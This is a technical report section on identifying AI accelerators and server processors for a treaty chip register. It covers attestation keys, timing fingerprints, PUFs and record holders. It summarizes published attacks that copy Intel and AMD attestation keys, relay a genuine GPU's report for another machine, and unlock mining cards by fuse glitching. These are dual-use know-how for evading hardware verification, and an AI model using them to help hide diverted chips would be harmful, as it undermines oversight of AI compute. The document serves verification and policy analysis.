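AMD's EPYC server processors have keys for confidential computing that resemble NVIDIA's. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a security processor on the chip derives a signing key, called the VCEK, from fused secrets and the firmware versions. The reports it signs with this key normally include a chip ID. The verifier sends the chip ID and firmware versions to AMD's public key server, which returns the matching certificate. Because the VCEK changes with the firmware, a register of chips should store the chip ID.

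AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates for each processor family. An inspector who has saved a chip's certificate can check it against the list without telling AMD which chip it is, whereas an OCSP query to NVIDIA identifies the certificate being checked. AMD's system is less convenient for a register in that it lets cloud companies sign with an alternative key, the VLEK, whose certificate omits the chip ID. AMD offers this key because some cloud companies do not want customers to know which physical chip they are using. A VLEK signature still proves that the processor is genuine, but not which one it is, so a register that included EPYC processors would need signatures made with the VCEK.

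Intel's equivalent takes two steps, as Chantasantitam and colleagues describe. The processor produces a report with a code that only software on the same machine can check. A protected Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the code and turns the report into a "quote" that outsiders can verify, using a provisioning certification key. Intel's certificate for that key includes an identifier for the platform, which can mean all the processors in a multi-processor server. The identifier is useful for recognizing a server but gives no information about its accelerators.

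Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and a record of the software the server started. Its manufacturer gives it a permanent endorsement key, usually with a certificate. The TPM normally signs reports with a separate attestation key, partly to protect users' privacy. To check that this key belongs to the TPM, the verifier names the key and encrypts a secret that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the named attestation key. Once the verifier gets the secret back, it can trust reports signed with the attestation key.

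NVIDIA says it ships each of its switch trays with an attestation key already in the TPM and a certificate for that key. On some servers the TPM is a small plug-in card, so a register that relied on the TPM would need a way to link it to the rest of the machine.

| Part | Key behind the signature | Value for a register to store | What the value identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU, Hopper or later | Device identity key | Public key or its hash | The GPU |
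| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 adapter | Factory-certified device key | Factory certificate | The adapter |
| AMD EPYC processor | VCEK | Chip ID | The processor |
| Intel processor with confidential computing | Provisioning certification key | Platform identifier | One processor or a set |
| TPM | Endorsement key | Public key or its hash | The TPM |

### AMD Instinct, Google, Amazon and Huawei

Only the GPU row in this table is about an accelerator. Whether other companies' accelerators have comparable certificates matters a great deal for a register, but there is less public information about them than about NVIDIA's.

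AMD's key server and chip IDs are for its EPYC processors, and they do not identify Instinct accelerators in the same server. AMD's work on Caliptra and the Open Compute certificate specification makes device certificates for Instinct plausible. Whoever runs a register would need AMD to confirm, for each model, whether an outsider can challenge the accelerator itself to prove its identity.

Google puts its own security chip, Titan, in its servers. The factory generates unique key material for each Titan chip and Google keeps a database of it, so the company already has something like a cryptographic register of its machines. But Titan is separate from Google's accelerator, the TPU. A signature from Titan would identify the machine or board the chip was attached to, and Google would have to show how firmly that machine or board was tied to particular TPUs.

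Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers customers signed attestations that let them confirm what software has started on the virtual machines they rent. These attestations come from the Nitro system, which runs the virtual machines on AWS servers, and are not designed to identify the server's Trainium accelerator to an outsider. AWS signs them itself, so an inspector checking AWS's own chips would be relying on the signature of the company under inspection. Google's position is similar, while NVIDIA usually signs certificates for chips that somebody else will own.

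In 2024, Huawei researchers published a confidential computing design in which the company's Ascend accelerators would attest to their own state. The design does not establish that the Ascend chips on sale have individual certificates. A foreign inspector would also have to trust Huawei to issue certificates only to real chips, and would have little leverage if it issued extra ones. For now, a register could list the die IDs of Ascend chips, but it should record that they came from software and not from a signed answer.

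## Where cryptographic identity has failed

A signed answer identifies a chip only if nobody else has the chip's key and the answer comes from the machine under inspection. Researchers have defeated both conditions, mostly on server processors. In some attacks, they copied a key so that another computer could answer as the device. In others, they passed off a genuine device's answer as another machine's without copying a key. Revoking the certificate can limit the damage from a copied key, but this can happen late or not at all.

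### Copied keys in Intel processors

*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in which a processor does confidential computing. The researchers copied the provisioning certification key, on which Intel's attestation rests, from Intel server processors. The processors had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's verification system gave them its highest trust rating.

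The attacker needs administrator control of the server and brief physical access to its memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000 secondhand, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and that the attacker needs to connect it only once. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time at about 15 minutes. At either speed, an owner could repeat the attack on hundreds of servers.

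Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Two attacks published a month earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. WireTap also extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes for under $1,000.

Anyone with a copied key can sign any report on any computer, even one with another company's processor. The TEE.fail researchers signed a report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification with the top rating. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

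The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5 EPYC processors, the researchers recovered signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the VCEK, which the processor uses to sign its own reports. According to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from both companies, which is more than the researchers claim in their own summary.

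TEE.fail would make a register's entries for Intel processors less trustworthy, because an owner could sell a registered server and have another computer answer with the sold server's processor key. The eight H100s in that server have their own keys, and TEE.fail did not copy any of those.

### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered a more powerful secret from an older AMD product, the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), which was the first to support SEV-SNP, AMD's current form of confidential computing. This is the root secret from which a Milan processor derives its VCEKs. The attack uses only software, but it requires full control of the server, including the ability to replace its firmware, which an owner can do through the BMC. Shen and Qin have published their code, so a second attacker would need much less skill than they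 did.

A root secret is worth more than a single signing key because of the way AMD limits the damage from theft. Each layer of firmware has a security version number $v$ between 0 and 255. In simplified form, the processor starts with the root secret $s_{255}$ and applies a one-way function $H$ until it reaches the number of the firmware it is running:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v).$$

The signing key comes from the result. A thief who steals $s_{10}$ can compute the lower-numbered secrets but not $s_{11}$, so updating the firmware to version 11 makes the stolen secret useless for new reports. A thief who has $s_{255}$ can compute all the others, so no update helps, and the thief can sign reports that claim any firmware version, including versions the processor has never run.

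AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need for action, because their attack depends on an older flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a notice about the first step of the attack, describes that step as a legacy problem that AMD fixed in 2021 and says current firmware is not affected. This is a fair answer for a company that keeps its servers up to date and wants to keep intruders out, but a dishonest owner could go back to the old firmware, take the secret and then reinstall the current version. According to Shen and Qin, the processor's first boot code does not prevent this, and AMD cannot change that code after manufacture.

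The software attack applies to Milan, and Shen and Qin do not claim that it works on later generations. Other researchers had already recovered such secrets from Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors in 2021, using physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another physical attack, which might let an attacker run their own code on the security processor of EPYC chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series. The notice does not mention stolen keys, but the security processor signs the reports, so a register that relied on EPYC chip IDs should require the firmware versions in which AMD fixed the problem.

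### No published copy of an accelerator's key

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the extraction of a device identity key from an NVIDIA data-center GPU. AMD's Instinct accelerators are harder to assess because there is little public information on whether they have such keys.

The lack of a published attack on NVIDIA's keys is encouraging but not strong evidence that they are safe. H100s are expensive to destroy in testing, and few people outside NVIDIA can study their closed firmware. A government that had found an attack would have no reason to announce it. The GPU is probably harder to attack than an Intel server for at least one physical reason. Its memory is inside the chip package, so an attacker cannot easily reach the connection between the memory and the processor.

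The closest published results concern an older NVIDIA die, the GA100. NVIDIA used it in the A100 accelerator and in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card with much of its memory and computing power disabled. In a September talk at a hacker conference, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) presented a way to remove the mining card's limits by software, which made 64 gigabytes of memory available instead of 8 or 10. In November, Kate (2026) reported being able to set any fuse on the die permanently, in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. Kate turned an 8-gigabyte mining card into the near equivalent of an 80-gigabyte A100. The modified card runs about 1.2 times as fast as a real A100 because it uses working parts of the die that NVIDIA disables on every A100. Leong (2026) gives the cost as $8 in the headline *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*.

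Neither Krohn nor Kate reports obtaining an identity key, and GPUs of the A100's generation cannot produce attestation evidence anyway. But Kate's result weakens a different identifier, the die ID. Unless NVIDIA added a check field, the holder of a GA100 may be able to alter its die ID, though probably not to copy another chip's. Kate does not report trying to alter it.

Both results are also a problem for registers that cover only powerful products. A rule that listed A100s but not mining cards would miss a mining card that now does an A100's work. Kate's modified cards report only the name "NVIDIA Graphics Device", so an inspector looking for A100s by product name would miss them too.

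Secrets fused into NVIDIA chips have been exposed before, though not from accelerators. Temkin (2018) disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra mobile processors that let someone with USB access read the secrets in their fuses. The flaw was in the first code a Tegra runs, before the chip blocks access to those secrets. An H100 also depends on its first code being sound, though the Tegra flaw does not imply that the H100 has one.

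### A genuine GPU that answers for another machine

TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation without NVIDIA's keys by presenting a valid report from a GPU in a different computer as the attacker's own. In tests on dstack, a tool for running confidential applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. According to Goodin, the weakness affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

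The GPU's signature shows that a genuine GPU produced the report, but not which virtual machine that GPU is serving. Customers rely on the processor for that link, because its report is supposed to confirm that trustworthy software in a protected virtual machine collected the GPU's report. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on clusters of servers, describes the processor as the "trust anchor" for a GPU in confidential mode. If somebody can forge the processor's report, untrustworthy software can supply a report from a GPU anywhere.

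Unlike the customers in this experiment, who would accept a report from any genuine H100, an inspector with a register knows which public key to expect for each entry. If the owner rented an H100 to answer a challenge, the signature would be valid but the key would not match the register.

The owner who declared 1,000 H100s and secretly sold 100 would therefore have to get answers from those same 100 chips. The buyer would need to keep them connected and let them respond whenever the inspector sent a nonce. This would be inconvenient, but a buyer who wanted the chips badly enough might agree to it as a condition of the sale. The owner would not need to copy any GPU's key. If the inspector also wanted a processor's report as evidence that each GPU was in the declared server, the owner would have to forge that report too, which TEE.fail has made cheap.

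Adding more cryptography to the same exchange may not solve the problem. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. These systems protect a customer's data, so the details differ from those of an inspection, but in both cases the evidence covers a machine's software and not its location.

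### When the manufacturer calls the attack out of scope

Intel responded that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that Intel does not promise its products will withstand them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. AMD had given the same reason earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to another physical attack on memory, from researchers at KU Leuven and other universities. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

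Cost and engineering explain part of this. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would make servers significantly more expensive to own. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the affected processors with an update, because the weakness is in the hardware that encrypts memory. AMD also called the 2026 attack on its security processor out of scope, but still released fixes.

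The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is defensible for most cloud customers. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and strict rules about who can touch a server, and it would lose a great deal of business if customers learned that it had attacked its own machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The exclusion matters little to the customer as long as the company that runs the chip also keeps strangers away from it.

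A register is meant to check the owner, who also employs the guards. The owner already has administrator access, can open any server without explaining why, and can use attack equipment without hiding it. The manufacturers treat this kind of access as an exception, but it is the normal case in an inspection. Intel's and AMD's assurances therefore provide very little evidence about whether an owner could copy a processor's identity, and a treaty that relied on them would depend on protection the companies have declined to promise.

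Manufacturers have not always made this limit clear. Goodin found that NVIDIA had described its confidential computing as protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", which somebody drafting a register might reasonably believe. HD Moore, a security researcher Goodin interviewed, was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point", and for a register his objection is correct.

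### How far one copied key reaches

Each device has its own key, so in a register that lists individual keys, one copied key endangers only one entry. To hide the sale, the owner who sold 100 H100s would have to copy all 100 keys before the chips left. How much protection this gives depends on how hard each key is to copy. If an H100's key were as easy to copy as an Intel processor's, 100 copies at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, and equipment would cost about $10 per chip. If copying a key took a month in a laboratory and often destroyed the chip, hiding a sale this way would be impractical.

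One copied key does much more damage when a verifier accepts any genuine device. Some blockchain networks used to admit any computer that could present a valid attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. They could have used the same copied key to present any number of false machines, to this network or others, until somebody revoked it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the two attacks either already had another check on who could join or added one. Several now keep small registers of approved machines.

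A register can make the same mistake if its software checks only whether signatures are valid. Comparing each answer with the public key on file prevents this. Searching the register for repeated keys finds copies that more than one owner has declared. The table shows what these comparisons and revocation can repair.

| Situation | Would comparing keys reveal it? | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|---|
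| One key answers for many entries | Yes | Ends all the false answers at once |
| The original and a copy are at two declared sites | Yes | Ends both, so the genuine chip needs another proof of identity |
| The copy is at a declared site and the original is abroad, undeclared | No | Ends the false answers, if somebody learns of the copy |
| A sold chip answers for its substitute | No | Ends the false answers, if somebody learns of the arrangement |

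The third row matters most for diverted chips. The seller keeps the key but gives the buyer the chip. The buyer never has to attest, since the chip computes just as well without attesting. The register therefore contains exactly one device with that key, as it should.

Copies of the keys might also come from the manufacturers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand it over. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, a government with that material could impersonate any of the affected processors without touching one, and no inspection of the chips would reveal it. Other parties to a treaty would want to know about this risk before relying on the keys.

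### Late revocation and its limits

A compromised key is revoked only after someone learns that it is no longer secret. A copied key produces the same signatures as the original, and the chip it came from can keep working normally. The first sign may be a duplicate entry in the register, a tip from an informant, or a seized chip whose public key matches that of a chip supposedly still in its owner's data center.

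Manufacturers may be slow to withdraw trust from hardware with a publicly known weakness. Unmitigated Risk's timeline records that in 2022 Intel's system still rated vulnerable platforms as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaw. One reason for delay is that honest customers own most of the affected machines. Revoking every processor that TEE.fail could attack would cut off several generations of servers to stop a few owners who might have copied a key, but if Intel waited for proof that a particular machine's key had been copied, it would miss most of the copies.

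A factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identifier, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, so an honest owner could re-register the machine and the old key would no longer count. But the reset does not repair the hardware, so a dishonest owner could copy the new key too. An H100's identity key is stored in fuses, so a reset would not replace it. If that key were revoked, the register would have to identify the chip by its die ID and serial number, preferably read by an inspector on a trusted computer.

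Revoking a certificate also does not show whether earlier answers were genuine. If NVIDIA revoked an H100's certificate in June, the register would still hold valid answers from March, April and May, and it might be unclear whether the owner had copied the key before or after those answers. A register should record when an inspector last examined the chip in person, because every remote answer after that date becomes doubtful if the key turns out to have been copied.

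## Identifying a chip by its physical timing

If an owner can copy a chip's key, a register needs an identifier that is harder to copy. Manufacturing leaves the transistors and wires of every die slightly different in size, so some parts of one die run a little faster than the same parts of another. Unlike a die ID, these differences are not assigned, and a forger cannot peel them off or overwrite them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes checking the location of AI chips with such a physical fingerprint instead of a key, because someone with physical access might extract the key.

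### Timing the paths across a die

The processing blocks of an NVIDIA GPU share a cache, a fast memory on the die. The cache consists of slices in different places, so a block gets data from some slices sooner than from others. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured these delays on a data-center card with 142 active blocks. A read took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, or 89 to 136 nanoseconds. A simple formula accounts for 87% of the variation:

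$$L(s,r) \approx \mu + a(s) + b(r).$$

Here $L(s,r)$ is the delay between block $s$ and slice $r$, $\mu$ is the average delay, and $a(s)$ and $b(r)$ are corrections for the positions of the block and the slice. The 142 values of $a(s)$ can serve as a fingerprint of the die.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, turned this kind of measurement into a test that a customer can run on a rented GPU without administrator rights:

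1. A program places one task on each processing block, and each task reads its block's number from the GPU.
2. The tasks take turns, so that only one uses the memory during a measurement.
3. Each task makes a chain of reads, in which one read has to finish before the next begins.
4. The program records the average delay for each pair of block and memory region.
5. A second program condenses the results and hashes them together with the code and settings.

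The result is a small file that a verifier can check without a GPU. Alpay and Alpay call it a certificate, but no manufacturer signs it.

To test stability, they kept an RTX 5090 gaming card at full load for six hours and took a fingerprint about once a minute. The median jitter was 0.09 cycles, about 0.025% of the average delay. They then compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. For each of the 358 blocks on the two cards, a classifier found the block with the most similar pattern of delays, ignoring overall speed. That block was always on the same card.

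That accuracy does not show that the method can distinguish two H100s, because the cards tested are different products. One has 170 active blocks and the other has 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting blocks. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limitation and cite two earlier papers as evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart. But those papers are about spying on other programs that share a GPU or a server, not about identifying individual GPUs.

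### The layout gives away the model

Alpay and Alpay have stronger evidence that timing can identify a GPU's model. They timed uncached reads from 64 places across the GPU's main memory. The older V100 showed no division into groups. The H200's blocks fell into two groups of 66, and crossing between the halves added 31 cycles. The B200's fell into two groups of 74, one for each die, and crossing between dies added 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds.

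These layouts are part of the design, so all chips of the same model should share them. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports the same double peak in memory delays on every B200 tested. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic instead of delays, which also identify a GPU's model but not the individual GPU.

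Identifying the model would still be useful for a register. If the owner who sold 100 H100s had replaced them with cheaper cards, a timing measurement that had not been faked would show a layout that didn't match an H100's. Timing might also help identify the modified mining cards that report only a generic product name.

### Telling identical models apart

Research on telling apart GPUs of the same model began with concerns about online privacy. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, tested whether a website could recognize a visitor's computer among others with the same hardware and software. Their web page gave the graphics processor a series of small drawing tasks and timed them. The study covered 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. Accuracy ranged from 96% for ten NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards to 37% for six Samsung phones.

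The researchers swapped parts between two office computers whose processors had built-in graphics hardware. Swapping the hard drives made no difference to the classifier's results. When they swapped the processors, the classifier identified each computer as the other, which showed that the fingerprint came from the chip.

Later methods measured the order in which parts of the GPU reached a shared counter or lock. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, found this up to 1.5 times as accurate as the older method on six identical computers with GTX 1650 cards, and 16 times as fast. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, picked the right device out of 500 70% of the time. That is far better than the 0.2% expected from guessing, but not accurate enough for a register.

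In 2026 two groups tested identical data-center GPUs. Alpay and Başaran compared two L40s and told them apart with 100% accuracy, even though their average delays differed by only 0.28 cycles. Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s, which use the same die design as the H100 with more memory. They had the processing blocks race to increase a counter, and recorded the number that each block saw when it got there. They compared two fingerprints $x$ and $y$ by adding up the differences between their entries,

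$$D(x,y)=\sum_i |x_i-y_i|,$$

and matched each new fingerprint to the closest one on file. They made ten runs per GPU with each of two settings, 480 in all, and used eight of every ten for enrollment and two for testing.

| Identical GPUs | Number | Correct matches | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10% |
| NVIDIA L40 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
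| NVIDIA H200, one run | 24 | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA H200, better of two runs | 24 | 100% | 4.2% |

The H200 test is the best evidence so far that timing could identify individual H100s. With two runs per check, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 98.5% to 100%.

The L40 result is harder to extend to a large register. NVIDIA disables two of the 144 blocks on each L40 die, and Alpay and Başaran think the choice of blocks probably contributes to the fingerprint. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two blocks from 144, so in a register of a million L40s, about 100 cards would share each pattern on average. If NVIDIA always disables neighboring blocks in fixed pairs, there are only 72 patterns, and about 14,000 cards would share each one. Small differences in speed would have to distinguish cards with the same pattern, and a test of two cards can't show whether they do.

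### Stopping a recorded answer

A fixed fingerprint is hard to manufacture but easy to record. Li, Fu and Luo (2015) warn in *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* that anyone who has seen one could store it in another device and impersonate the original. The certificates of Alpay and Alpay have the same weakness. Their hashes show that nobody changed the data after the program produced the file, but not that the data came from the declared GPU. An owner who controlled the server could record a chip's fingerprint, sell the chip, and submit the old measurements with a little noise added.

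Tee and Happel address this with a seed, a number that the inspector chooses for each check. It determines which parts of the GPU race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The inspector uses each seed only once. Unlike an attestation nonce, a seed works only if the inspector has already recorded the chip's fingerprint for it, which makes enrollment slow. A run takes about 2.9 seconds. Recording fingerprints for five years of daily checks, with eight runs per seed, would take about 12 hours per chip. For weekly checks, it would take less than two hours.

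The owner must also be unable to predict the answers. Someone with 1,000 H100s could run the program millions of times before selling any chips, then use the results to train a model that imitates the ones sold. Nobody has shown whether this would work on the H200 test. Tee and Happel expect that finding out would take several rounds of attempted attacks, and suggest keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs so that an owner can't prepare for all of them.

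Seeds do not prevent borrowing, because a sold chip can still compute the right answer from its new location. Tee and Happel would detect this by timing the whole reply, but the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, so a small change in its speed could hide a large distance. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so each millisecond saved allows the chip to be another 100 kilometers from the inspector's server. An owner who made the program 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometers.

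Alpay and Alpay avoid this problem by timing the network separately. In their B200 test, they used 168 measurement points around the world to place the server within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and rule out all 11 false locations they tried. But the replies came from the server's network connection, not the GPU, so an owner could leave an ordinary computer at the declared site to send them while the GPU ran the fingerprinting program somewhere else.

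### Physical unclonable functions

A chipmaker can also use manufacturing differences deliberately by building in a physical unclonable function (PUF). A PUF takes a challenge and returns a response that depends on the individual chip. Some PUFs accept many challenges, while others have only one response, which the chip uses to make a secret key.

A common type of physical unclonable function (PUF) uses SRAM, the fast memory found in most processors. Each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny imbalances make most cells favor the same value every time. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) describes an enrollment step in which the chip powers up several times to find the stable cells. The chip also needs error correction, because a single wrong bit would ruin a key. If each of 256 cells had a 1% chance of being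 wrong, all of them would be right only about 8% of the time.

Unlike a key stored in fuses, a key derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF) does not exist while the power is off, so a laboratory can't simply open the chip and read it from storage. Once the chip is running, though, the key can leak like any other. A PUF also doesn't stop a genuine chip from answering an identity check on behalf of another chip.

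Software cannot usually add an SRAM PUF to a finished accelerator, because it would have to read the memory before anything overwrites the start-up values. Van Aubel and colleagues found usable start-up patterns in an old NVIDIA graphics card, the GTX 295, but not in a newer one. Li and colleagues proposed a PUF based on differences in speed between GPU cores. Their design would take two bits from each of 128 cores to make a 256-bit key, but would need extra measuring circuits on the die.

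No maker of a leading AI accelerator appears to document a PUF as the source of the chip's identity key. NVIDIA burns the H100's key into fuses. The nearest example is the CEC1736, a separate security chip on some H100 boards. Microchip advertises a 384-bit PUF in the CEC1736 that protects a unique root key. That PUF identifies the security chip, which would stay on the board if somebody moved the GPU. Ansari cites Arslan, who considers PUFs a possible way to identify chips securely but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

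### Enrollment and errors at scale

Someone other than the owner has to take a chip's first timing fingerprint, preferably before the chip is sold, because the owner could otherwise enroll a substitute. The manufacturer could take it during factory testing. For the millions of chips already in use, an inspector would have to measure whatever chip was in the server, after checking its other identifiers.

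Fingerprints could be of some use to inspectors even without factory enrollment. If inspectors measured the chips at one site in March and found the same fingerprints at another site in April, they would know that the owner had moved the chips between inspections.

The error rate matters most when an investigator has a chip with no other identifier and wants to find it in a register. The H200 test had 276 possible pairs of GPUs. Even if none of them had looked alike, that few pairs could not rule out a rate of about one matching pair in a hundred. At that rate, a chip would have about 100,000 lookalikes in a register of ten million. For a search of that register to have less than a 1% chance of any false match, the rate would have to be below one in a billion.

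Checking a chip against a single claimed entry is much easier than identifying it among many. If each substitute had a 1% chance of passing, an inspector would expect to catch 99 of every 100. But the H200 test always selected the closest fingerprint on file, so it would have matched even an unregistered GPU to one of the 24. A register would need a cutoff for how close a match must be, and a stricter cutoff would reject more genuine chips. If 1.2% of genuine chips failed, the same share that the test misidentified from a single run, a site with 10,000 chips would have 120 false alarms. Repeating the test should clear most of them if the cause is random noise.

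### Ageing and repair

An accelerator may be in use for five years or more, and no published test of a data-center GPU's fingerprint has lasted nearly that long. In the longest test of identical models, Laor and colleagues followed 21 office computers for 24 days. Their method stayed better than guessing throughout, but its accuracy fell slightly in one of the two browsers. Li and colleagues point out that GPU cores slow down with wear, which could change a fingerprint based on speed. An inspector could allow for gradual change by updating the fingerprint on file after each successful check, if checks were frequent enough.

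Working conditions also affect a chip's timing. Alpay and Başaran found that each block's average delay on the L40 hardly changed during an hour at full load, but finer details of the timing did change. A model trained on an idle card to recognize individual blocks was right 99% of the time when that card was idle, but only 8.5% of the time under load. Retraining it under load raised its accuracy to 91%. An inspector should therefore specify the workload for both enrollment and checks, or enroll each chip under several conditions. Tee and Happel also want tests at different temperatures, after transport, and after the power has been off.

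Repairs should cause less trouble. A replacement module contains a new die, which needs its own enrollment. If a workshop moves a die to another board, the fingerprint should move with it, as it did when Laor and colleagues swapped processors. But the new board may cool the chip differently or supply power less steadily, and nobody has published a test of an accelerator before and after such a move.

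## Who can read each identifier and who holds the records

A timing fingerprint is useless without an earlier measurement of the same chip. The other identifiers, such as serial numbers and certificates, also have to be compared with a record of what the device should report. An inspector can read the identifier, but somebody else usually holds that record.

### From the factory to the inspection

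The chip designer, such as NVIDIA or AMD, has the earliest access. It usually specifies the tests for each die, and a foundry or a test contractor runs them. These companies can read the die ID with probes before there is a board, an operating system or an owner to interfere. A packaging company then joins the die to its memory and can record which die went into which package. It doesn't normally see the board serial number, because the package is mounted on a board later.

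The server maker is the first company to have all the identifiers in one place. Its workers scan the labels on the modules and its test software starts the finished machine, so it could collect serial numbers, PDIs and signed responses in one session. After delivery, it loses this access unless a customer returns a part or allows remote support.

The data-center operator can read nearly every identifier by logging in as an administrator or opening the machines, but it also controls what most later readers see. A cloud tenant, who rents computing time on the operator's machines, never sees the hardware. The driver tools in a rented virtual machine often show a GPU's UUID, which the cloud company could falsify, though it could not falsify a GPU's signed answer. Where the cloud offers attestation, an inspector could therefore rent GPUs as an ordinary customer and check their public keys against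 a register. This might expose undeclared chips but not missing ones, since the company chooses which GPUs to rent out.

Customs officers can open goods without the owner's consent, but they have little time and usually only a scanner. To read more than the label on an H100 module from an eight-GPU server, they need a matching baseboard, which a central laboratory could keep. A treaty inspector has whatever rights the treaty grants. Even with a right of entry, the inspector needs the operator's staff to stop jobs, open machines and supply passwords.

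| Reader | Label | Board serial number in memory | Die ID or PDI | Signed answer | Equipment | Must the owner cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Factory testers | Only after the sale |
| Foundry and packager | Package marks only | No | Yes | Only if they load or test the keys | Wafer probes, package testers | No |
| Server maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scanner, test software | Only after delivery |
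| Data-center operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Administrator account | It usually is the owner |
| Cloud tenant | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the cloud offers it | Rented virtual machine | Yes |
| Customs officer | Yes | In a laboratory | In a laboratory | In a laboratory | Scanner, then a trusted computer and baseboard | No |
| Treaty inspector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scanner and a trusted computer | Yes, in practice |

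A "yes" for the signed answer applies only to products that support attestation.

### Knowing what the number should be

Suppose an inspector reads the serial number 1560220011008, one of the samples in NVIDIA's guide, on a card. To judge whether it is right, the inspector has to find out whether NVIDIA issued it, for which product, who bought the card and whether a warranty replacement has since retired the number, and no single company is likely to have all this information.

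Test and packaging records go back furthest and can connect a die's position on its wafer with its test results, its package and eventually its module. The operator of a register could use these records to check that a die ID and a board serial number belong together.

Server makers keep build records, which show the parts in each chassis and the customer who ordered it. Gigabyte used its records to connect the rack in Shanghai with a buyer in Malaysia. Warranty systems record later changes, such as the serial number of a replacement module, but only when the owner reports a failure.

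| Company | Records it keeps, or very probably keeps | What an outsider can look up |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Die tests, issued serial numbers, warranty replacements, device certificates | Whether a certificate is revoked; firmware reference values |
| AMD | Die tests, certificates for EPYC processors | The certificate for a given EPYC chip ID; a revocation list |
| Intel | Certificates for server processors | Revocation lists |
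| Dell | Original parts, warranty and repairs of each server | Warranty and original configuration for a given service tag |
| Gigabyte | Serial numbers of racks and the customers who bought them | Nothing about buyers |
| Google | Key material for each Titan security chip | Nothing about individual machines |
| Huawei | Serial numbers and presumably die IDs | No known way to check a die ID |

None of these lookups shows who currently owns a chip. Dell's lookup can also help a forger, who can enter a genuine service tag to find out what the machine should contain.

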